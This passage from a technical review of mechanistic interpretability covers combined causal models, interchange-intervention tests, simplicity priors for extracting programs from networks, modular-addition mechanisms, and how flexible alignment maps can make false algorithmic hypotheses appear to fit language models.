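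The trivial model computes the total directly, and it is the only candidate that can't fail at any layer. A combined model could therefore get a perfect score by assigning every input to the trivial model. To expose this, Pîslar and colleagues report both faithfulness, which is interchange intervention accuracy, and strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to a model other than the trivial one.

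The search for a good division has four steps:

1. For each candidate, swap every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do with all the others. Add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest.
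4. Give whatever is left to the trivial model.

In a worked example with a threshold of 0.4, x, y and z can each be 1 or 2, which gives eight inputs. One candidate averages 0.29 over all pairs, but 0.45 over its best five inputs. A second candidate has no successful pairs among the other three inputs, so those go to the trivial model. The result has a strength of 5/8 and a faithfulness of 0.45.

For the adding network, Pîslar and colleagues applied the search to layer 7. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combining "the layer carries y" with "the layer carries x + y" covered more inputs than either hypothesis alone, and combining all the candidates covered the most. This is consistent with the layer having already added two numbers for some inputs while still holding them separately for others. At a threshold of 0.8, combining hypotheses gave no advantage.

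They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". The network might work from the inside outwards, or it might use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inwards, which turns "not (not X and Y)" into "X or not Y". At layer 10, no single candidate in these comparisons covered more than half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, but one combination of candidates covered 75% and another 88%. With a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every candidate covered all the inputs by itself.

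On this task, 80% is hardly better than the score expected at a location that carries no relevant information. A swap there never changes the answer, so the hypothesis that the location carries X is wrong only when it predicts a change. It predicts a change only if the two inputs have different values of X and the rest of the expression lets X matter. The values differ half the time, and X matters in half of those cases, so the hypothesis would still score about 75%.

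### Using the groups to find a missing variable

Pîslar and colleagues choose among candidates that people have already written down. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the groups to work out what a candidate lacks. They discard inputs that the network gets wrong and look for a location where the candidate scores well above chance but far from perfectly. They then sort the inputs into groups in which at least 98% of pairs succeed in both directions, put the rest in a last group, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

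A clear example is a GPT-2 small network trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C each depend on whether certain symbols in a sequence match. The first, crude hypothesis was that a location in the network carries the final answer, and one location scored 0.78. Sorting the inputs gave two groups, one where "A and B" was always false and one where it was always true.

When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a location that carries only C looks as if it carries the answer. If the location carries only C, the prediction fails only when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". With A, B and C each true half the time, this happens in ½ × (2 × ¼ × ¾), or 19%, of swaps. The expected score is therefore 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured, which supports this reading.

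They then added "A and B" as a separate variable and found a location that matched it almost perfectly. This match is also evidence against the alternative formula "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer but never computes "A and B". The new variable matched an earlier location less well. Sorting the inputs again produced a group in which A was always false, which suggested that A and B were separate parts.

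Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, which is generous because someone has to recognise what the members of a group have in common, and the researchers already had names for A, B and C. High agreement within a group can also be automatic. In the group where "A and B" is true, every answer is true, so swaps within that group should not change anything.

The same problem weakens their test on Llama-3.1-8B, where they looked for directions that carry the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3% of swaps on new examples succeeded. When they sorted the cities, they found a mostly English-speaking group and a mostly Spanish-speaking group, each with a score of about 98%. But when both cities in a swap are English-speaking, the answer should stay "English", so a swap that had no effect would also count as a success. The requirement from 2021 would have ruled out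 a group with only one language.

A test on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is more convincing. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs succeeded in both directions, and the good group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same weakness in the middle of lists by inspecting each position, whereas here the sorting revealed it.

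Swaps between these positions change the answer, so agreement isn't automatic. A classifier that used only the position picked out inputs on which 90% of swaps succeeded, and one that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%. These classifiers improved the account of where the hypothesis applies but not the hypothesis itself, and the middle of the list still needs another explanation.

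### When a list of cases becomes memorisation

Any hypothesis can fit if the inputs are split into enough groups. In the method of Pîslar and colleagues, only pairs within the same group count towards the threshold. If 1,000 inputs are split into ten equal groups, about 90% of the pairs drop out of the test. If every input has its own group, no pairs are left to test, and the combined model is just a list of inputs.

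Narrowing the inputs also makes rival hypotheses harder to tell apart. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model whose output depends on X₁ but not X₂, and whose only permitted inputs are (0,0) and (1,1). Its author argues that causal abstraction then cannot identify X₁ as the real cause. Li and colleagues' first group has a similar problem, because "the location carries the answer" and "the location carries C" make the same predictions for every input in it.

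Pîslar and colleagues limit the danger by favouring large groups and by penalizing a hypothesis for inputs left to the trivial model. They don't penalize additional models or a complicated division, as a penalty on program length would. They use the same pairs to determine the groups and the score, and they report no test on held-out inputs. Their division is a list, so it can't be used to make predictions about a new input, as the rule "x is at most 3" can.

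The alignment maps for the logic task are especially at risk of fitting individual inputs, which may partly explain the 88% figure. They were trained on 4,096 examples, the same as the number of ordered pairs of 64 inputs, so most of the pairs used for scoring had probably appeared in training. The maps also use 256 directions, although the differences between 64 activation vectors span at most 63 dimensions.

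Li and colleagues train their classifiers on 80% of the data and test them on the other 20%. Accurate predictions on the 20% show that the boundary between groups is regular enough to predict, but not that the hypothesis is right within a group. The accuracy of swaps on the inputs selected by the classifier is therefore the more useful result.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid separate cases by adding the mechanisms together. In their lists of twenty statements, one signal points to a position p, another to the entity l that goes with a word in the question, and a third directly to an entity r. The predicted score for the entity in statement i is

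w · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + a(l)·[i = l] + b(r)·[i = r],

where N is a bell curve centred on p, and each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula has 44 adjustable numbers: w, three for the width of the curve, and twenty each for a and b. The researchers fitted it to 70% of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and kept 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. They also removed parts of the formula to see whether each was needed. The table shows how similar the predicted probabilities were to the model's, with 1 as a perfect match, for questions about the first, second or third entity in a statement.

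| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the word signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the direct pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a single point | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every entity | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Letting the position be imprecise, with no other mechanism added, gives much of the improvement over the single-point hypothesis. Adding the word signal and the pointer improves the fit further, though each is nearly unnecessary for one kind of question. The formula has only 44 numbers, too few to memorise the thousands of combinations. But the held-out test is fairly easy, because every position in the test combinations also occurs in training. As a harder test, the researchers put filler sentences between the statements. The pattern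 held at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler the position signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first statement.

### Do different groups need different algorithms?

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted a single circuit from a mixture of addition problems and questions about objects in boxes. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit extracted from addition alone also scored 0.92 on addition, but it scored −0.17 on the box questions. A single circuit with a high score can therefore contain two mechanisms.

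Rai and colleagues then grouped examples by which connections mattered for each, and compared these groups with random ones. In seven pairs of task variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Their grouping produced a clear division in four of these pairs, and random grouping showed a boundary in two. In the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit worked on both variants, their groups were not consistently better than random ones.

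The opposite mistake is to see two mechanisms where there is one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of words, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found only with rare words also helped the models copy common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected a difference.

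Researchers could test combined causal models in a similar way, without new experiments, by reporting how well each candidate fits the inputs assigned to another. The method already scores every candidate on all pairs before it divides the inputs. If two candidates fit the same inputs equally well, the boundary between them is arbitrary.

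## How do the available primitives and the preference for simplicity shape the result?

A penalty on program length discourages explanations that split the inputs into many groups, because each extra group takes more code. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A rule that takes 7 symbols in one language can take 79 in another, so two searches that use different languages may return different explanations of the same network, even if both penalize length.

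### Simplicity in bits

MIPS chooses its grids by description length, and the same measure can score any hypothesis H on data D:

L(H) + L(D|H).

The first term is the number of bits needed to write H down, and the second is the number needed to correct its errors. A crude formula takes few bits to write but many to correct, while a list of every answer takes many bits to write and needs no corrections.

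Choosing the hypothesis with the smallest total means choosing the most probable one under a particular prior, which is the probability each hypothesis has before anyone looks at the data. This prior is 2^(−L(H)), so each extra bit halves it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) links it to typing programs at random. If every bit is a coin flip, a particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and a particular 11-bit program has a 1 in 2,048 chance. If two programs fit the data equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one is therefore about a thousand times as probable.

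Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, measures the complexity of a formula's structure as k·log n, where k is the number of nodes in its tree and n the number of distinct symbols. If the language includes the tangent, tan(x) has two nodes and two symbols and takes 2 bits. Without it, the same function can be written as sin(x)/cos(x), which has five nodes and four symbols and takes 10 bits, so its prior probability is 256 times lower.

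### A constant that can decide the outcome

There is a limit to how much the language matters. Take two programming languages, A and B, that can each express any computation. Anyone with a program in B can run it in A by putting an interpreter for B in front of it. If K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x, then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in the other direction with another constant. This is the invariance theorem. Since c doesn't depend on x, the two languages nearly agree about anything whose shortest program is much longer than the interpreter.

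Programs extracted from networks are usually much shorter than that. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the theorem allows a 20-bit program in B to need 10,020 bits in A. It also doesn't guarantee that the shorter of two such programs in B will be shorter in A. The theorem doesn't apply to the formula languages that MIPS and PySR use, because those languages can't express every computation. A function with a short formula in one of them may have no formula in the other.

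Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because a language can give the shortest names to whatever somebody already finds probable. In their example, an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced modulo 19, fits the same three values and returns 9 for 0. The second function would be the simple one in a language that had a single symbol for it.

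### Four bits of parity

The parity of four bits a, b, c and d is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, which is true of eight of the 16 possible inputs. As an OR of ANDs, the rule needs one term for each of the eight, such as "a and not b and not c and not d". Each term has four literals (variables or negated variables), which makes 32. With XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, three operators are enough. A language that can add up a list needs only "sum mod 2". By Desmond's count, the costs are:

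| Operators | Program | Nodes | Distinct symbols | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | List of eight cases | 79 | 7 | 222 |
| XOR | a XOR b XOR c XOR d | 7 | 5 | 16 |
| Sum of a list, remainder | sum(list) mod 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Nesting the cases would halve the number of literals in the first program and shorten it to 115 bits, which is still about 100 bits longer than the second. The gap grows quickly with the number of input bits. With ten, the list of cases has 5,120 literals and the XOR formula has nine operators.

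The language MIPS uses affects the programs it extracts, because it can express a rule on bits only as a list of cases unless the answer depends only on the number of 1s. One of its tasks is to report whether the number of positions where two bit strings both have a 1 is odd so far. The rule is "a XOR (b AND c)", where a is the old answer and b and c are the new bits. Since this rule depends on more than the number of 1s, the program that Michaud and colleagues obtained lists four cases with twelve literals. A reader might easily conclude from it that the network is doing something complicated.

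MIPS also uses program length to choose a network's variables. In the network for binary addition, it chooses the output and the carry. The four clusters could instead be labelled with the carry and "output XOR carry", which is 1 if one or two of the previous carry and the two digits are 1. The program would then have to combine both bits to get its output. It would also always be correct, but it would be longer.

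The clusters' parallelogram shape is separate evidence for the shorter program, because under that program's labelling the output and the carry each have their own direction. Under the other labelling, changing only the second bit means moving along one diagonal or the other, depending on the first bit, so no single direction represents the second bit. If a network's clusters are irregular, their shape can't be used in this way to check a choice based on program length.

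Extraction can fail even when the language can express the program. MIPS found the program for the parity of the last three bits but not the last four, although "sum mod 2" covers both. A network for the four-bit task has to distinguish 16 situations, which means too many clusters to try every labelling, so that step probably failed.

### Modular addition

A short program can match every output of a network without describing how the network computes them. Modular addition means adding a and b and taking the remainder after division by p. A search whose primitives include integers and "mod", and that fits only the outputs, will return (a + b) mod p, however the network computes it.

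*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a different procedure inside small transformers trained on this task. They place the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and add by rotation. For w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, the network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them according to identities such as

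cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer. Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4. The two rotations add up to 9/7 of a full turn, which ends at the same point as 2/7. The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.62 for 1 and 3, and lower for the rest. The networks combine several frequencies, which makes the right answer stand out more.

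These networks represent sums as points on a circle, so when p = 7, a sum of 9 and a sum of 2 are the same point. Reading (a + b) mod p as two steps, addition and then reduction, is therefore misleading, because it implies that the activations distinguish the two sums before the reduction. The two-step reading is more accurate for Llama's answers about months, where Feucht and colleagues found a sum of 14 before its conversion to February.

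Both programs compute the same function, so no set of inputs and outputs can be evidence for the circle program over the other. The circle program is also longer, partly because it has to list the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the neuron's starting weights determine which one wins. A description of the network should include these accidents of initialization, though a program for the task doesn't need to.

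The ranking can change if the data include activations. Suppose the circle program is 100 bits longer than (a + b) mod p, and the researchers record one activation, to 8 bits, for each of 113 values of a. The circle program can calculate these activations, apart from small corrections. The other program needs a 904-bit list of them, which makes its total description longer.

MIPS does use activations, and for addition modulo 3 it returned (b + a)%3. That network has a single hidden value, so its states can only lie along a line, not in a circle. MIPS failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, although only one constant in the rule changes. Those networks have between two and 67 hidden values. If some of them arrange their states in a circle, MIPS may be unable to read them because it looks for a grid, and the corners of a regular pentagon, for example, don't fit on any regular grid.

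Adding sines and cosines to the language would help with many of these networks. They also suit a recurrent network in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), where waves at two frequencies fit the relevant quantities with errors below 1%. But *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that the weights in some simpler networks follow nearly square waves, jumping between two values. A search without a square wave among its primitives would have to approximate it with many sines, or return one smooth sine that misses the jumps.

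The choice of primitives can determine whether two networks seem to run the same algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out two earlier accounts of modular addition. "Clock" networks add the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines, while "pizza" networks add the two points as vectors. These are different programs when written with sines and cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead describes each neuron by the numbers it responds to, which are roughly evenly spaced. Described this way, both kinds of network run the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

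### How a missing primitive shows

| | MIPS, on integers | D-RASP | PySR, as Tan and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitives | Ten operations, in formulas of up to six symbols | A library of named operations, with arbitrary matrices as a fallback | +, ×, 1/x, sin, exp |
| What it can't express | The larger of two numbers | Layer normalisation with a varying divisor | "If", exact remainders, rounding |
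| How failure shows | A program that runs but gives wrong answers | An unnamed matrix, or less than 90% agreement with the network | A long formula that may fit rather well |

The larger of two numbers is (a + b + |a − b|)/2. This formula takes eight symbols before dividing by 2, and MIPS has no division. When MIPS finds no formula that fits, it returns the formula "a", so the program still runs, but testing it will reveal the failure.

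When D-RASP lacks a primitive for an operation, the extracted program doesn't fully explain that operation. In a network that sorts numbers, attention favours the smallest number larger than the current one. The library used by Huang and colleagues has no such operation, so the program contains a matrix instead, and a person has to recognise the pattern in it. With 30 different numbers, the matrix has 900 entries, so a search that scored it by description length would penalise it heavily, even though "next larger number" expresses the same pattern in a few bits.

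Failures are hardest to notice with PySR, because it always returns some formula. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) tested it on data consisting of the number 31 plus random noise. At its default settings, PySR returned a formula far more complicated than a constant in all 12 combinations of sample size and noise level. It scores each formula by its improvement over the next simpler one, and a constant has no simpler formula to improve on. Their own method, which minimises description length, chose a constant every time.

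A network's activations contain no random noise, but inputs left out of the search can act like noise. PySR might then return a constant as the formula for a component, using none of the inputs it was given.

### Searching every short formula

Exhaustive symbolic regression removes one source of error by generating every formula up to a certain size from a chosen set of operators. It scores each formula by

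−log(likelihood) + k·log n + Σ log cⱼ + Σ (½ log Iᵢ + log|θᵢ|) − (p/2) log 3.

The first term is the information needed to correct the errors, and the second is the information needed to specify the structure. The whole numbers cⱼ come from simplifying the formula. Each of the p adjustable constants θᵢ takes more information to specify if it is large or if the data determine it precisely. Iᵢ measures this precision. According to *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022), the usual information criteria penalise adjustable constants but ignore the complexity of the formula's form.

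Desmond describes a test in which six programs searched for a formula to fit 100,000 noiseless points from a bell curve. One, an exhaustive search, found the curve as θ₁ · θ₀^(x²), with seven nodes and constants of 0.3989 and 0.6065, which are 1/√(2π) and 1/√e. Another, Operon, found it in a longer form with 11 nodes. The remaining four, including PySR, found only approximations. So if PySR finds no simple formula for a network component, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

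Obtaining this guarantee takes about 200 hours of processor time for a search up to ten nodes. The published version handles only one input variable, and most network components have far more.

Even a complete search can rank a wrong formula first. For 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times, the method ranked a simple power law above the equation of standard cosmology, with odds of 1,240 to 1. Desmond does not conclude that standard cosmology is wrong, because the two formulas nearly coincide over the measured range and there are too few measurements to justify the longer one. In a study of galaxies, even when the data were simulated from a known formula, the method ranked formulas that behave differently at very low accelerations above it. Researchers who study a network have an advantage because they can run it on as many inputs as they like, including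 inputs on which the rival formulas disagree.

### Learning what to expect

A search can also build its own primitives. DreamCoder, a program synthesis system that Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2021, solves a set of tasks, looks for code that recurs in the solutions, and adds it to its language. These additions can shorten later programs. For example, defining XOR with only AND, OR and NOT takes nine nodes, but four-bit parity then takes only seven more, instead of 79 without the definition. Later systems speed up the search for recurring code or use a language model to write the programs.

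Each new primitive also slightly lengthens the programs that don't use it, because every symbol has to be picked from a larger set. Ebtekar and colleagues give the extreme case of an imaginary library containing every possible book, which is useless because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself. A learned library of primitives also reflects the tasks it came from. DreamCoder's tasks included processing lists and drawing pictures, and primitives that help with those may not help to describe a network.

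Another option is to keep the operators and learn which combinations to expect. The formulas sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) have the same symbols and therefore the same structural cost, but sums of sines are far more common in physics. Desmond describes a prior that learns such patterns from a collection of known equations, and applies it to cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion thought to have taken place just after the Big Bang. The unknown is a function of one quantity, φ, and only three measured numbers constrain it. With two different sets of operators, the ordinary structural cost selected

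exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))).

With a prior learned from published theories of inflation, the top-ranked expression was θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) for one set of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) for the other. Desmond considers these expressions more reasonable, but the data contributed little to the change.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use a prior that reproduces how often each operator occurs in a collection of formulas, and *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (2026) uses the same approach to infer which variables influence one another over time. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that the prior matters less as data accumulate, provided it gives the true formula a nonzero probability. But this holds only for formulas that make different predictions. More examples of modular addition will never correct a prior that favours (a + b) mod p over the circle, because the two agree on every example. A good prior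 for networks would have to come from known network mechanisms, and there are still few of these, mostly from small models.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Some researchers argue that training favours simple functions, which would be a reason to expect a simple program to be right. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews evidence that networks with random weights compute simple functions of bits far more often than complex ones. This bias disappears in the "chaotic" regime, roughly that of deep networks with large random weights. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite a proof that the functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weights.

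Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a more exact connection. Many training procedures include weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights towards zero. Musat considered networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight as a multiple of a small step δ. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program for a function f. The smallest weights with which such a network can compute f satisfy

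Σ|weight|^p / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where p is at least 1 and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every non-zero weight has size δ, the left side is simply the number of non-zero weights. The logarithm arises because a weight's position in a large matrix also stores information. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights.

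The theorem strongly supports a link between small weights and short programs, but it concerns only the best possible weights, which training may not find. Musat also found that the link doesn't extend to random weights. As networks with independently drawn weights get larger, either almost none of them have small weights or almost none produce any output. Because the theorem is about very long programs, it gives no reason to prefer a 16-bit program over an 8-bit one.

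Even if networks had a strong tendency to learn simple functions, that wouldn't show which mechanism a network uses. The program (a + b) mod p and the circle program compute the same function, so evidence that networks tend to learn this function supports both equally.

A function can be short in a given language but not simple for a network, or the reverse. Parity takes a few symbols in Python, but none of the transformers that Huang and colleagues trained on it generalised to longer inputs. Modular addition looks like a large table of unrelated answers, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how a network can compute every entry from the same few waves. Program length and simplicity for the network often agree when the language resembles the network, as with D-RASP and the small transformers that generalised to longer inputs.

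The result also depends on when in training the program is extracted. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* divides training on modular addition into three phases. The network first memorises the examples, then builds the circle mechanism, and then loses the memorised answers through weight decay. A short program extracted in the middle phase would describe the circle mechanism but miss the memorised answers that the network still stores.

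*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* provides an extreme example, from networks trained with so many false answers that they never learned to generalise. Their weights still contained the wave pattern for modular addition. Idealised networks built from the extracted pattern got 95.8% of the answers right, while the original networks got 0.40%. The short description fitted the task and a structure in the weights well, but it was a very bad account of what the networks did.

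Researchers could use networks with known mechanisms to measure how trustworthy short programs are. They could extract the shortest program and some slightly longer ones from each network, in several languages, and compare how often they pass interchange-intervention tests on the network's internal variables. If the shortest programs in a language passed much more often, brevity in that language would be evidence that a program extracted from a similar network matches its mechanism.

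## How many different algorithms can fit the same network?

An interchange intervention always tests a program together with an alignment map, and a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any program pass. Sutter and colleagues proved this for maps that rewrite each layer's activations as an equally long list of new numbers. The rewriting must be reversible but can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated. The map assigns one or more of the new numbers to each high-level variable. A swap replaces a variable's numbers with those from the source run, then converts the whole list back into activations.

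The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
2. Two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps a trace, however faint, of the whole input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own place, in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
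5. The network gives the right outputs when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if their numbers have unlimited precision. Trained networks could violate it, but when the researchers ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, no two gave the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail in a language model with a very large vocabulary, though it seems to hold in practice.

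If all five hold, any algorithm that solves the task passes every interchange intervention on the network.

### A lookup table in the map

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first makes each of the new numbers take a different value for every hidden state that can occur before a swap in that layer. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than such states. Any one of the new numbers is then enough to determine the whole hidden state, and therefore the value of every high-level variable.

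A swap puts a number that identifies the source next to numbers that identify the base. If the two states differ, this combination cannot occur without a swap, so the map can convert it into any activations. The proof uses activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts for this base and source. Small changes in the activations leave the output the same, so infinitely many would work. The map can therefore use different activations for each combination, which keeps it reversible.

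For the network that adds x, y and z, model A stores x + y and model B stores y + z. Model C, a deliberately contrived alternative, stores whether x is above 5. It outputs the correct sum if the stored answer is right for x and 0 otherwise. Without interventions the stored answer is always right, so C solves the task too. A map for each model only has to produce the outputs in that model's column.

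| Source | Base | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| (7, 5, 4) | (1, 2, 3) | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 5, 6) | 9 | 12 | 0 |

With single digits, there are 999,000 swaps between two different inputs, so each map is effectively a lookup table with 999,000 entries. All three models score 100% on the same network. The map contains the algorithm under test, and the later layers only turn the chosen activations into an answer. Kolen objected that the observer's choices create the automaton extracted from a network, and that objection applies fully here.

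### Neurons, directions and flexible maps

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map. The simplest swaps selected neurons, the second swaps directions, as distributed alignment search normally does, and the third uses a reversible neural network to transform the activations nonlinearly.

The main test network has three layers of 16 neurons. It receives four short vectors and computes whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. It is right more than 99% of the time. One candidate algorithm computes both equalities as separate steps, another computes only the first one separately, and a third copies the first vector and then does everything else in one step.

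Selected neurons generally gave the lowest scores. The first two algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer with the nonlinear map, but with directions they fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, as an earlier study had also found. That drop alone does not show that the network no longer keeps the equalities apart by the third layer, because the apparent location of a variable depended partly on the kind of map.

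The copying algorithm stayed near 50% with all three maps, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. The nonlinear map seems to have been too small. When the researchers trained it on 1.28 million swaps, it got at most 55% of them right, but when they trained it on only 1,000, it got more than 99% of those right. In practice, the map was then close to a lookup table.

The network's hidden states suggest why the larger task was hard. At the input, the closest pairs that agree on both equalities are about half as far apart as the closest pairs that don't, and in the third layer about one forty-fifth as far. The network still keeps the first vector, but it places inputs that differ only in such details so close together that a map of limited size can hardly separate them. In this case, the size limit kept a poor hypothesis from passing.

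### Networks that cannot do the task

Results on untrained networks are a stronger reason for doubt. The most complex map still reached over 80% on the equality network before any training, when its weights were random.

The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and uses it to pick the answer. Of the four model sizes, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned to complete these sentences correctly. Yet with random weights, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly. The two smallest matched it less well after training, perhaps because their activations had become harder to tell apart.

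A random network can't contain an algorithm for working out who receives a mango in a sentence. But different sentences produce different activations in it, so a flexible map can identify each sentence from its activations and supply the answer itself. The network's wrong answers on ordinary runs do little to worsen the fit, because most swaps produce activations that never occur on those runs.

The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly before, at and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their fit improved roughly as the model's accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe the linear maps, but they can't give a formal reason. The linear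 maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned a little of the task too.

### Reading one feature and writing another

Linear maps can't hold a large lookup table, but they can still make a false hypothesis appear to fit a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the absurd hypothesis that a competent English language model uses the gender of a subject to choose between "is" and "are". Such a model probably has a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, which it uses to choose between "he" and "she", and another that shifts its prediction from "is" to "are". A linear map can connect the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject makes the model predict "are".

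The formula for a swap shows how. When a linear map swaps a single number, it replaces the base activations h by

h + (r · (s − h)) w,

where s is the source, r is the direction along which the swap reads the difference, and w is the direction along which it writes. An invertible linear map only requires r · w = 1. A rotation, the usual choice, also requires r and w to be the same.

An addition model could have two activations, c and t, in some layer. c is 1 if the ones digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but later layers ignore it because earlier layers have already finished the sum. t is 0 on every ordinary run, but later layers would add 10 to the answer if t rose above 1.5 and subtract 10 if it fell below −1.5. Suppose a swap measures the difference between source and base along r = (1, 0) and adds that multiple of w = (1, 1) to the base. If the base is (c, t) = (−1, 0) and the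 source is (1, 0), the difference is 2, so the swap gives (1, 2) and the answer rises by 10. The reverse swap lowers it by 10, and a swap between inputs with the same carry changes nothing. These are the effects one would expect if the model added c to the tens digit as the carry, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100% even though the model never uses c.

A rotation works less well here because it has to write along the direction it reads. Its best choice lies halfway between c and t, which moves t by only 1. But if c were −2 or 2, the same rotation would move t by 2, and the false hypothesis would pass. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove versions of both results. Roughly, the results require that the inputs separate cleanly by the first feature, that some direction reliably steers the output, and that inputs with the same feature value lie close together. Rotations need a wider separation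 because they can't amplify it.

They call such a combination a parasite feature and looked for some in real models. Their main map was a rotation followed by a small linear map on just two of the resulting numbers. On the gender hypothesis, it shifted the odds between singular and plural more strongly than a rotation alone in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. In Qwen's best layer, the reported scores correspond to a typical shift by a factor of 17, compared with 8 for the rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone was enough, as both kinds of map reached factors of about 12.

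The second hypothesis is one that a researcher might seriously hold. A published benchmark for interpretability methods proposes that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether the ones digits carry when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations had failed to find this variable. The slightly larger map, trained on 34,400 pairs of sums, found something that behaved like it on 1,000 new ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then examined what it had found in layer 20:

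- They moved the activations to many points in the plane of the two numbers and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, in a region where the answer stayed the same. To change the answer by 10, they had to move along the other diagonal. For a variable they trusted, whether a subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions for their own outputs.
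- They removed the plane altogether. Llama's accuracy on additions was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% on average after they removed random planes.
- They trained new maps for nonsense hypotheses in which the carry changes the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9. Every one succeeded in at least 96.6% of swaps.

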